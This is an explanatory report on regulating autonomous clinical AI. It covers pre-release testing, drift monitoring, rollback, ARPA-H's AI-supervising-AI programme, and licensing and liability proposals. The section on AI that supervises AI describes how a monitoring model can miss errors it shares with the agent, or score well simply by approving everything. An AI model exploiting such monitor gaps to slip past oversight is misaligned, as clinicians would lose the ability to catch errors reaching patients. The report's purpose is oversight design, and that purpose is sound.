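Good systems would often fail under this rule. Suppose an AI makes minor errors in 1% of requests and serious errors in 1 in 10,000, and misses 1 in 1,000 hard stops. It would meet the first three limits on its first attempt only about 44% of the time, and within two attempts about 68% of the time. After a failure, doctors keep approving renewals for some months, which costs money and may delay some patients' medicine. The regulator should also test ordinary doctors on the simulated patients. If they miss 5% of the hard stops, a 1% limit for the AI may exclude a system that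 is better than current care.

Whether 1 in 270 is good enough depends on what happens after an error. Here a doctor would normally catch it within a working day, after the patient had taken a tablet or two. The same bound would be too weak to justify dropping most reviews, because a patient could then take the wrong drug for months. If the regulator wanted to rule out a serious-error rate above 1 in 10,000 before dropping them, it would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error in a single attempt.

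If the company later wanted to add spironolactone, a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels, it would have to test the AI on new simulated patients with high potassium or failing kidneys. A doctor would have to approve spironolactone renewals until the AI passed those tests. The company would not have to retest the label reader and identity check from scratch.

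## Monitoring after release and withdrawing autonomy

An AI that has passed every test can still get worse, even if nobody changes its software, because patients, equipment and medical practice change. A doctor who approves every decision may notice the decline, but once the AI acts alone, the hospital has to monitor for it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

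### What a hospital can monitor

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists many signals hospitals could track, including missing data, overrides, safety events and patient outcomes. The table applies the main kinds of signal to an AI that renews prescriptions.

| Signal | Example | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with no recent blood test | At once | Doesn't show whether decisions are wrong |
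| Decisions | Share of requests the AI approves | At once | Can stay steady while the AI approves the wrong patients |
| Escalations and overrides | Share of renewals that pharmacists question | Hours to days | Staff may question fewer as they come to trust the AI |
| Complaints and incident reports | A patient reports fainting | Days to months | Many harms go unreported |
| Outcomes | Admissions to hospital | Weeks to years | Often have other causes |

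None of these signals directly measures how often the AI is wrong. Radiology departments normally find mistakes through discrepancy audits, which compare different readings of the same image. Nash and colleagues point out that these audits stop working when no radiologist reads the image. They also expect incident reports to miss many errors, because people rarely report problems with medical devices. Clinicians therefore need to review a random sample of the AI's decisions.

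A computer should draw the sample from all recent decisions, including those that nobody questioned. If the company chooses the cases, or reviewers skip the long ones, the error rate may look too low. Reviewers should decide each case before they see the AI's answer. The hospital can also draw extra cases from high-risk groups, such as patients on anticlotting drugs, but must then give those cases less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

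### When to raise an alarm

Error counts vary by chance, so the hospital needs a rule for telling a bad week from a real decline. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes earlier work in which Prathapan and colleagues tracked an AI's performance with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which adds up small signs of trouble over time.

Suppose reviewers normally find that 2% of renewals are wrong, and the hospital wants to know if the rate doubles to 4%. The score starts at zero. Each wrong renewal in the sample adds 1 point and each correct one subtracts 0.03, but the score never goes below zero. At an error rate of 2% it tends to fall back to zero, while at 4% it tends to climb. If the alarm sounds at 5 points, it will detect the doubling after about 350 reviewed cases on average. If the rate stays at 2%, a false alarm will occur about once in 6,300 reviewed cases.

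How long this takes depends on how many cases clinicians review. The next table assumes that the AI renews 2,000 prescriptions a week and that each review takes five minutes. If the error rate doubles, the AI makes 40 more wrong renewals a week.

| Reviews per week | Clinicians' time per week | Average delay before the alarm | Extra wrong renewals by then | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Under 2 hours | 18 weeks | 700 | One in 6 years |
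| 100 | 8 hours | 3.5 weeks | 140 | One in 63 weeks |
| 400 | 33 hours | 6 days | 35 | One in 16 weeks |

The hospital could instead lower the alarm to 3 points. With 100 reviews a week, the average delay would fall to less than two weeks, but a false alarm would occur about every 12 weeks. Staff who investigate several false alarms may take the next alarm less seriously. A chart like this suits common errors, but a single case of a rare and dangerous error, such as renewing a drug despite signs of internal bleeding, should be enough to start an investigation.

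An alarm is useful only if someone is responsible for responding to it. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends assigning an owner for monitoring and setting "stop rules", and warns that many institutions use AI without a sustainable way to monitor it. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) proposes separate thresholds for a warning and for a stop, with temporary suspension when safety is threatened. The owner should be able to switch the AI off at night or on a weekend without the manufacturer's permission. The manufacturer should then check whether other sites have the same problem. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is asking whether professional societies and standards bodies should share these duties.

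### Why performance drifts

The right repair depends on the cause. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes dataset drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the same inputs come to mean something different. New laboratory instruments that give slightly different readings cause dataset drift, and new treatment guidelines can cause concept drift.

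An AI's error rate can rise because its patients have changed. An app that started with healthy young adults may attract older people with several diseases, whose cases are harder. The hospital can check for this by comparing error rates over time within each age and disease group. If those rates are steady, the AI is probably working as before on a more difficult mix of patients, although it may no longer be safe enough to act alone.

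Equipment also changes, often without the AI's maker knowing. *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen, 2025) covered 497 machines in the United Kingdom and found seven models, with two to seven software versions in use for each model. These differences can affect an AI's results. After a software update to mammography machines in Scotland, one AI would have recalled about three times as many women for further tests, although the AI had not changed.

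Google's mammography AI had a similar problem in its silent NHS trial. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the researchers had set its threshold using images from 2016. In 2023, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at another, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer machines may explain part of the change. In the stored images, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those on an older one from the same manufacturer. Results varied so much from week to week that the researchers warn drift will be hard to spot.

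Changes in medical practice can be harder to notice. If nurses start entering blood pressure an hour later, the field will be empty when an AI runs at the old time. If a new guideline lowers the blood pressure target, the AI's data will look normal, but the AI will keep treating patients to the old target.

### Four hospital systems that got worse

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at a large health-care organisation for 18 to 24 months. The models, their thresholds and their intended uses stayed the same, but all four performed worse than they had before release.

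| What the system predicts | AUC before release | AUC after the first six months | Calibration slope before release | Calibration slope after the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

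The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration measures how closely the predicted risks match what happens. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low. If an autonomous system with this problem sends home patients below a certain predicted risk, some of them will be in more danger than their scores suggest.

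The intensive-care model's calibration got worse before its AUC changed much. In the first six months, its calibration slope dropped to 0.88, while its AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have found the problem late.

The decline was more closely linked to missing and delayed data than to changes in patients' demographics. In the two acute-care systems, recent vital signs, laboratory results and parts of the clinical notes were increasingly missing when the model ran. A rise in missing data is a useful early warning because hospitals can measure it immediately, whereas confirmed outcomes took one to three days for the intensive-care model and up to eight weeks for the diagnostic one.

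The study found associations, so it does not prove that missing data caused the decline. Clinicians also saw the models' output, so some successful warnings may have been counted as errors. The four systems came from one organisation and advised clinicians, and Kopanitsa did not measure harm to patients. The model that Schinkel and colleagues monitored stayed stable, so decline is not inevitable. But Kopanitsa's results are a good reason not to rely on testing done before release.

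### Updating the model

A manufacturer can respond to drift by updating its model, but the update can introduce new errors. Predetermined change control plans, like the one in UpDoc's clearance, work well for foreseeable changes, such as retraining a model for a new scanner.

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends finding the cause of a decline in performance before changing the model. For example, if a laboratory has started sending potassium results to the wrong field, the hospital should fix the connection, because retraining the model on the faulty data could hide the problem.

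*PRIME 2.0* recommends that after any refinement, developers repeat all the tests that the model passed before release. They should compare the two versions case by case, because a better average can hide new mistakes. If the old version got 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, 25 of those 40 could be cases that the old version got right, and some of these new mistakes could be dangerous. The tests should also include new cases.

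Change control is harder when a product depends on another company's language model, which the supplier may update without notice. Lenz explains that US quality rules require a manufacturer to verify a device again when its design changes, but a generative device can drift without any distinct change. Covington notes that the FDA is asking how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect such updates.

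A contract can guarantee access to a fixed version of the model and months of notice before the supplier retires it. The manufacturer can also run the same test cases every night, as Innolitics has proposed, and look for changes in the answers. An unchanged language model can give different answers to the same question, so the manufacturer first has to measure how much the answers normally vary. A nightly test can also miss a change that affects only unusual patients. The safest arrangement is for the manufacturer to run its own copy of the model, because no supplier can then alter it. This is possible with models whose weights can be downloaded, but the manufacturer has to maintain the computers and security itself.

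### AI that supervises AI

Human review is slow and expensive. Through its ADVOCATE programme, the US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding an attempt to build an AI that can supervise other AI. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) sets out the requirements for two systems.

The first is an agent for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. A clinician will prescribe the agent, which will read data from the patient's medical records and wearable devices, answer questions and arrange care. It will also change some prescriptions on its own.

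The second is a supervisor that checks both what the patient tells the agent and what the agent proposes to do. It will estimate the risk, urgency and uncertainty of each case, then let the action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning gets worse, the supervisor must be able to switch it to a safe mode. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to replace the current practice of clinicians approving an AI's output before it affects care, and to work for other diseases as well.

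ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026 and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc will each build a patient agent. UpDoc's award is worth up to $9.2 million, and its partners include Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026). Atman will use a language model for conversation and leave clinical decisions to a fixed program with more than 9,000 criteria, according to *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026).

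Stanford University will build the supervisor in three layers. The first will pick out unusual cases, the second will screen them against rules, and the third will use a more powerful AI to investigate them and explain its findings. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the systems in their clinics, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate them independently.

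The solicitation sets a 39-month timetable, although the later announcement calls ADVOCATE a four-year programme. In the first year, teams build prototypes and test them on synthetic patients. In the second, the agents must do about as well as cardiologists with real or simulated patients, and their makers must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of the award. In the last 15 months, studies randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care. Haider Warraich, the programme's manager, expects the supervisor to be the harder part, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. But ARPA-H has chosen only one team to build it, so it can't be compared with a rival supervisor.

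### Whether two models make the same mistakes

By the end of the second year, ARPA-H wants the agent's serious error rate to be below 3% and the supervisor to be more than 95% successful at judging the agent's accuracy. If the second target means the share of decisions judged correctly, a supervisor could meet it by approving everything, since it would be right 97% of the time when 3% of decisions contain a serious error. Testers should measure separately how many serious errors the supervisor catches and how many safe decisions it sends to clinicians.

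Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions, 300 of them seriously wrong, and the supervisor has a 95% chance of catching each error. About 15 errors will reach patients. But if both systems rely on the same outdated guideline and it causes 100 of the 300 errors, the supervisor will approve all 100. It will also miss about 10 of the other 200, so about 110 serious errors will reach patients.

ARPA-H requires the two systems to be trained independently, partly to keep the supervisor from simply agreeing with the agent. This should help, but the programme excludes building foundation models from scratch, so both systems will adapt existing models that may have been trained on much of the same text. They will also use the same medical records, so a blood test missing from the records will be unavailable to both.

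Testers can measure how far the supervisor shares the diagnostic system's blind spots by planting errors of many kinds and recording which ones it misses. Clinicians should also keep reviewing a random sample of the decisions the supervisor approves, because errors that both systems make won't appear among the cases it flags. A supervisor that caught most errors within seconds could still be worth having, but it would not replace human audits.

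### How to reduce an AI's autonomy

A hospital doesn't always have to switch a faulty AI off completely.

| Response | When it fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one use | The fault affects one drug, clinic or patient group | The same fault may be present elsewhere |
| Return to review before each decision takes effect | Errors have increased and nobody knows why | Needs many clinicians at short notice |
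| Restore the previous version | The decline began with a software update | Doesn't help if patients or equipment have changed |
| Withdraw the AI | It has caused serious harm, or review cannot make it safe | Patients lose the service |

The hospital should choose these responses and their triggers before release, so that it can act within hours and investigate afterwards. Vara's monitoring system for mammograms already has such triggers.

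Returning to prior review takes far more staff than auditing. In the earlier example, auditing 100 renewals a week takes about eight hours, but reviewing all 2,000 in advance takes 167 hours, the work of more than four full-time doctors. If the hospital can't find enough doctors, it should accept fewer requests instead of rushing the reviews.

To be able to restore an old version, the manufacturer must keep a working copy and check that it still reads the hospital's current data. If the product depends on a supplier's language model, the old version may no longer exist. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a rollback plan for every update and, where warranted, new validation before a suspended system returns to use. The AI should operate autonomously again only after passing tests relevant to the fault, including tests on new cases.

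### Patients already in the AI's care

Switching off the AI does not correct the decisions it has already made. With 100 reviews a week, the hospital in the example discovers the problem after about 3.5 weeks. By then the AI has renewed 7,000 prescriptions, about 280 of them wrongly. Checking all 7,000 would take more than 580 hours, so clinicians should start with the most dangerous drugs and with patients whose records lack important test results.

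Meanwhile, patients still need treatment, and suddenly stopping some drugs is dangerous. For example, stopping a beta-blocker can worsen chest pain or trigger a heart attack in someone with heart disease. A clinician may therefore need to authorise a short supply before completing a full review. Patients should also learn that the AI made a mistake, which symptoms to watch for and whom to call.

Handing over a patient is more complicated when treatment is still changing. People with heart failure often take four kinds of medicine, and clinicians increase the doses over months while checking blood pressure and kidney function. A doctor who takes over halfway needs the current doses, the reasons for recent changes and the date of the next blood test. The AI should keep a short, up-to-date summary of this information, because it may be unable to produce one after it fails.

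When an AI reads images, the hospital can usually retrieve the stored images and have specialists read those the AI cleared. Insulin pump users need to know how to manage their own doses, and they need supplies at home in case the pump stops working.

### Keeping clinicians able to take over

These plans depend on having clinicians who can still do the work. A hospital may have cut staff because the AI saved time, and the remaining doctors may be out of practice, like some doctors who use AI during colonoscopies.

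Nash and colleagues describe how this could happen in radiology. If AI reports all the clearly normal chest X-rays, radiologists will see mostly abnormal or difficult ones. They may become less confident in calling an image normal, and reading only hard cases could tire them and lead to more errors. Trainees would also have fewer chances to learn what normal variation looks like. Nash and colleagues raise these concerns but do not measure the effects.

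One proposal for keeping up skills is to give radiologists a random selection of normal X-rays and have trainees read some images that the AI has already cleared. The hospital can also use these readings as its audit sample, which helps detect drift. It needs to check that trainees' readings are accurate before it counts their disagreements with the AI as AI errors.

Hospitals could also practise working without the AI, for instance one day every few months. Staff would find out how long patients wait, which tasks they have forgotten how to do and whether they can get the records they need. If a clinic can't treat its urgent patients safely during an exercise, it should hire more staff or give the AI less of the work before a real failure.

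## Licensing AI as clinicians are licensed

Doctors earn independence in steps. In the United States, they pass a series of exams, treat patients under supervision as residents, and receive a licence from a state medical board. They must renew the licence and can lose it. Several groups have proposed a similar process for autonomous AI, and the FDA's competency-based approach borrows from it. The proposals differ on who would grant the licence and what an AI would have to show first.

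### The main proposals

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, *JAMA*, April 2026) sets out one plan. Alon Bergman explained the plan to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors.

An AI model would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then see a set number of patients at a clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for particular tasks at that clinic. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps but need a clinician to prescribe. The licence would last a year or two, with monitoring throughout.

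Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to run this process. Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026) reports that he and his co-authors consider the FDA's rules for drugs and devices "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems".

Ezekiel Emanuel also co-wrote the August essay arguing that a doctor's review can make a good AI's results worse. The two positions are compatible if supervision is temporary, but the AI then has to be evaluated during the supervised period on its own answers, before a doctor corrects them.

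Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, had proposed licensing five months earlier. They start from the problem that one product may combine one company's model, another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins, which leaves nobody clearly accountable to regulators, as Penn LDI explains. Their answer is to license the base model, on which the other companies build. The licensing authority would specify its scope of practice and the minimum performance it needs, according to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*

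This gives the regulator one company to hold responsible. But patients use the finished product, with its own instructions and data, where a good base model can still fail. Bergman's licence for a single setting avoids that problem but requires many more assessments.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the institute. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the September version, under which a state would license a company whose AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without supervision of each case. A new service would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one once it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent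 human healthcare provider".

The state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but a state with too few reviewers would license AI it had not examined. The "reasonably prudent" performance standard is also hard to apply, because it comes from malpractice law, where a court judges whether one provider acted acceptably in one case. A state licensing an AI would still have to decide which errors to count and how many to allow.

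| Proposal | Who decides | What gets the licence | Evidence required | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergman and colleagues | A new federal office | A model in one setting | Exams, then supervised cases | Defined tasks; renewal every one or two years |
| Bressman and colleagues | A central authority, either the FDA or a new office | The base model | Minimum performance for its scope | Scope set by the authority |
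| Cicero Institute | The state | The company | Performance at least equal to a prudent human provider's | New restrictions on scope need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board |

### What an exam predicts

A licensing exam tests only a small sample of what a doctor must know, but it is still useful because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can work out the right treatment for a written case can usually also see that a patient is struggling to breathe. Candidates have also spent years in medical school, where teachers have watched them with patients.

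An AI's abilities may not go together in this way. McCoy, a critic interviewed by Medscape (2026), says AI has a "fragile frontier", meaning a model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. He thinks AI needs its own tests, not just adapted doctors' exams. The gaps between models' scores on knowledge tests, on patient-safety evaluations and in conversation with people support his view. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, but they would probably also pass a doctor's exam easily, so Bergman's first step would exclude few of them.

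The supervised period would therefore have to provide most of the evidence that an AI is safe, and it would need to be longer for an AI than for a doctor. Suppose a resident and an AI each treat 1,000 patients without a serious error. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors for either could still be as high as about 1 in 333. A hospital can reasonably trust the resident anyway, because thousands of earlier residents with similar training and scores became safe doctors. A new model has no such predecessors, and an older model's good record may not apply to it. Testers can partly make up for this by adding simulated emergencies to the AI's cases.

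### Errors that repeat in every clinic

A doctor's mistaken belief puts only that doctor's patients at risk. Suppose a doctor wrongly thinks that two drugs are safe together and sees 5,000 patients a year, of whom one in 1,000 takes both. The mistake endangers five people a year. If an AI with the same error sees five million patients, it endangers 5,000 of them. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another clinic may get it from the same model.

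Once someone discovers an error, it is easier to correct in software than in doctors, because one update can fix it everywhere, while a thousand doctors with a bad habit would each have to learn about it and change.

A licence for AI should therefore limit the number of patients as well as the tasks. If an AI has treated 3,000 patients without serious harm, its true rate of serious harm could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a licence for 10,000 patients would lead to about ten serious harms, and a licence for a million to about 1,000. Bergman's licence covers one setting, which limits the harm at first. But if 500 clinics obtain licences for the same model, each based on its own small trial, the total risk is large, and only someone who combines the results can measure it.

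### How to discipline software

A medical board can question doctors, restrict their practice or end their careers, and the prospect of this encourages them to be careful. Software can't be deterred this way, so penalties have to fall on its maker. A fine will change the maker's behaviour only if it exceeds what the maker saved by not preventing the fault, and a small start-up may close without paying. A regulator could therefore require insurance or a deposit before granting a licence.

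In one respect, a diagnostic error by software is easier to investigate than one by a doctor. If the company has kept the exact version and its inputs, investigators can rerun the case and change one detail at a time to find the cause. A doctor can explain a decision, but the explanation may be incomplete or mistaken.

Revoking a licence is harder. When a board suspends one doctor, colleagues can usually take over the patients, but suspending a widely used model could leave thousands of patients without care on the same day. A company could also make a slightly different version of a suspended model and apply again, so the rules have to define when a new version counts as a new applicant. That definition also matters for renewal. Vara updated its mammogram software ten times in less than two years, so a two-year licence could cover ten versions that nobody had examined separately.

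### The Federation of State Medical Boards

State medical boards license and discipline US doctors. Their umbrella organisation, the Federation of State Medical Boards, has 69 members, according to slides by a Federation lawyer in BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). The Federation writes model policies, which take effect only if states adopt them.

The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 policy emphasised human accountability (FSMB (2024)), and JD Supra reports that it made doctors answerable for the AI output they use. That rule suits assistive AI, but with autonomous AI there may be no doctor who made the decision or even saw the case.

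In May 2026, the Federation set up a workgroup to fill this gap, with particular emphasis on AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) gives it four tasks:

- assess current rules and the evidence on safety, including state sandboxes;
- examine business models such as AI telemedicine sold directly to patients;
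- identify regulatory gaps and risks to patients;
- identify good practice for boards on supervision, patient assessment, consent, disclosure, record-keeping and standards of care.

The Federation's recommendations followed in December. It wants tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, and wants such AI to meet doctor-level standards. Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, notes that the recommendations could have major implications for the companies if state boards adopt them.

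The strictness of a doctor-level standard depends on what boards compare. If they compare average accuracy, a model could pass despite making a rare error that a careful doctor would avoid. If they also require it to meet a doctor's duties, such as assessing the patient properly and keeping full records, an app that relies on a short questionnaire may fail even if most of its answers are right. The second approach protects patients better, although some duties, such as a physical examination, make little sense for a task like reading a retinal photograph.

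Boards may also lack the power to enforce the standard. Utah's medical board, for example, could not stop the Doctronic pilot. By August 2026, four states had sandboxes for health AI and there were proposals for seven more, according to BOC's presentation slides. Boards may also lack staff with the expertise to judge AI. Rittenberg (2025), in an editor's note on Bressman's proposal, considers boards well placed to license people but doubts they can develop enough of that expertise. She expects a central regulator will still have to test models for potential harm.

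### The American Medical Association

The AMA, the largest US doctors' organisation, accepts that AI may take on clinical functions but opposes giving it a doctor's licence. In its October 2026 governance framework, the AMA says that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Nonalgorithmic reports that a footnote in the framework defines "licensure" as permission for an AI system to work in a defined clinical capacity and rules out a licence to practise medicine. In November, the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*).

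The difference is partly in wording, since Bergman's licence also covers defined tasks and depends on performance. But the AMA's definition would rule out the Cicero Institute's approach, in which the company becomes a health-care provider. A patient who hears that a service is "licensed" might reasonably assume it has a doctor's training and duties, so the AMA's narrower term would cause less confusion.

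The AMA's policies are harder to reconcile. In June 2026, it adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, according to Physicians Practice (2026). Four months later, its framework described how AI could earn clinical authority. The two are compatible if a doctor must always approve the final decision, but then AI would have little authority to earn. Some members wanted a stricter policy, and a resolution submitted in March asked the AMA to draft legislation that would prohibit the Federation from enabling independent licences for AI "providers" (AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026)).

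Doctors have a financial interest in limiting competition from AI, and the Cicero Institute's bill states that regulation must not protect that interest. But the bill also caps some damages and makes new restrictions hard to pass, which benefits AI companies. Having an interest in the outcome does not make either side's argument wrong.

### Whether AI prescription renewal is unauthorised practice

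On July 30, 2026, Public Citizen (2026) and ten other groups, including a union and an association of social workers, asked the Federation to push state boards to oppose AI prescription renewal until regulators had reviewed its legality and safety.

Like Utah's medical board, the groups argue that renewing a prescription takes medical judgement. They regard that judgement as the practice of medicine, which the law reserves for licensed people. No software holds a medical licence, so an AI that renews prescriptions alone may be practising without one. The groups add that a pilot that begins lawfully could become unlicensed practice as its doctors go from reviewing every case to reviewing only a few.

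The argument is harder to make in Utah, because the legislature created the office that can relax the licensing rules and each prescription goes out under a human doctor's licence. That leaves the question of whether a doctor can lawfully prescribe for a patient whose case the doctor has not seen. A company whose AI renewed prescriptions on its own would find it much harder to defend itself in a state without a regulatory sandbox.

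The groups ask boards to adopt five principles:

- a licensed clinician should remain accountable for each diagnosis, prescription and treatment recommendation, and meaningfully review the patient's circumstances;
- boards should require records of when clinicians overrule the AI;
- companies should tell patients when AI is involved and how far a doctor reviews its work;
- companies should keep records of what the AI relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded;
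- boards should work with federal regulators where the software may be a medical device.

The middle three would improve almost any pilot, whether or not a doctor approves each decision. The first would rule out autonomous AI for these tasks, however safe it proved. It combines accountability with review, but a doctor or company could be accountable for a system's results without reading every case. It also assumes that review works, but the law professor Nicholson Price argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). The groups themselves warn that busy doctors may simply approve whatever the AI suggests.

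Their complaint about the evidence is stronger. They point out that companies have relied on simulations, studies by their own staff and tests in settings other than the renewal of long-term medicines, on which there is little independent research. Doctronic's own staff carried out its study, which covered urgent-care consultations rather than renewals, though it did not rely on simulations.

### The argument from access

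Delay also harms patients, and a ban on autonomous AI would leave some waiting. Doctronic's founders argue that the greatest risk is to keep relying on a system that cannot meet demand, Axios reports. Bergman argues that AI that assists doctors lets each of them see more patients, but the number of doctors still limits how many patients can be seen, and heavier workloads may drive some doctors to quit. He concludes that only AI working with little or no supervision can close a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors.

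This depends a lot on the place. Suppose, for example, that a doctor's errors seriously harm 10 of every 1,000 patients and an AI's errors seriously harm 20, but patients can use the AI at once and have to wait for the doctor.

| Serious harms per 1,000 patients | Rural area, six-week wait | City, next-day appointment |
|---|---|---|
| From waiting for a doctor | 30 | 1 |
| From the doctor's errors | 10 | 10 |
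| **Total with a doctor** | **40** | **11** |
| **Total with the AI** | **20** | **20** |

The AI makes twice as many harmful errors as the doctor. It still halves the total harm in the rural area, but nearly doubles it in the city. The access argument therefore supports a licence restricted to places with long waits, but only weakly supports an app that anyone in the state can download. Companies may prefer cities, where there are more customers, so a regulator would have to write the restriction into the licence.

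Places without doctors would also still need them if they used AI. Doctronic's AI referred more than a quarter of renewal requests to a doctor, so a clinic using it would still need one, probably by video. Easier access to care may increase demand. According to Axios, the research company PitchBook predicts that AI will raise US health costs for five to seven years by leading to more diagnoses and treatment.

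### Who is liable when the AI is wrong

The Digital Medicine Society reports that legal and professional standards still hold doctors responsible for clinical decisions that AI has influenced. This becomes unfair to doctors as they lose the ability to check the AI's decisions. It can also fail patients if a court finds that a doctor who never saw the case did nothing wrong.

The AMA's October liability brief would divide responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) explains that Bressman and colleagues would move liability from the clinician to the developer as the AI becomes more independent. The Cicero Institute's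 bill would treat the company as the patient's provider and require insurance. But it would cap damages for pain and suffering in sandbox cases, and the doctor named as medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's output.

Suppose an AI renews a blood-pressure drug for a woman whose kidneys are failing. Her blood test showed the problem, but the hospital's computers had stopped sending results to the AI. Under the AMA's approach, the developer is at fault if the AI should have refused to act without a recent test, and the hospital is at fault if it ignored a warning about the broken connection. A doctor who is named on the renewal but never saw the case would bear little responsibility.

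The division seems fair, but it is hard for the patient to use because she has to find out what went wrong inside two organisations, and each can blame the other. A simpler rule would let her claim from the licensed company, which could then recover part of the money from the hospital. This would also give the company a reason to check a hospital's data connections before letting the AI work there. Under any rule, she needs the records, and Public Citizen warns that patients face serious obstacles to getting them.

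Whether an injured patient is compensated also depends on the kind of legal claim. In a malpractice case, the court decides whether the provider fell below a reasonable standard of care, while in a product-liability case it decides whether the product was defective. An AI that makes fewer mistakes than doctors on average may not count as defective, so a patient hurt by one of its mistakes might win nothing. Lawmakers could instead create a fund that pays patients without proof of fault, as the United States does for some vaccine injuries. Companies would pay into the fund according to how many patients their AI treats.

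### Federal devices and state medical practice

The FDA regulates medical devices, and the states regulate the practice of medicine. This division can work when software advises a doctor. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the FDA has no authority over some software that gives clinicians information or recommendations, provided the clinicians do not primarily rely on it, but it still regulates software that analyses medical images (the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026)). The lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson told Law360 that the reasoning at the time was that the doctor makes the decision and the state board regulates the doctor.

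Autonomous AI fits both categories. It is a product intended to diagnose or treat disease, which is the federal definition of a device, and it does work that states reserve for licensed people. A company may therefore need permission from both the FDA and the state. An AI that the FDA has authorised to prescribe could still be barred in a state where only humans may prescribe. If a state licensed an AI that the FDA had not authorised, the company could still be breaking federal law by selling it.

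The Cicero Institute tries to avoid the second problem by defining clinical AI as a professional service rather than a commercial device. An earlier version, the institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), asserts state sovereignty over the practice of medicine. This probably would not work if the FDA objected, because federal law takes precedence and its definition of a device depends on what the product is for, whatever a state calls it. Congress could settle the question for prescribing. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that Bressman and colleagues discuss, would let AI prescribe without a human's approval if both the state and the FDA had authorised it.

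In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws on AI. Bergman points out that an executive order cannot override state law by itself, since that power belongs to Congress. He wants a statute that makes federal certification of an AI's competence binding on the states but leaves them in charge of scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. Under that division, a state could still accept that an AI is competent to prescribe and then use its scope-of-practice rules to forbid it.

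Federal approval can also affect a patient's right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Clearance through the 510(k) route, which most AI devices use, generally does not. If Congress creates a federal licence for AI, it will have to specify which of these rules applies. A licence that blocked such claims would leave injured patients dependent on the regulator at a time when doctors were no longer checking each of the AI's decisions.
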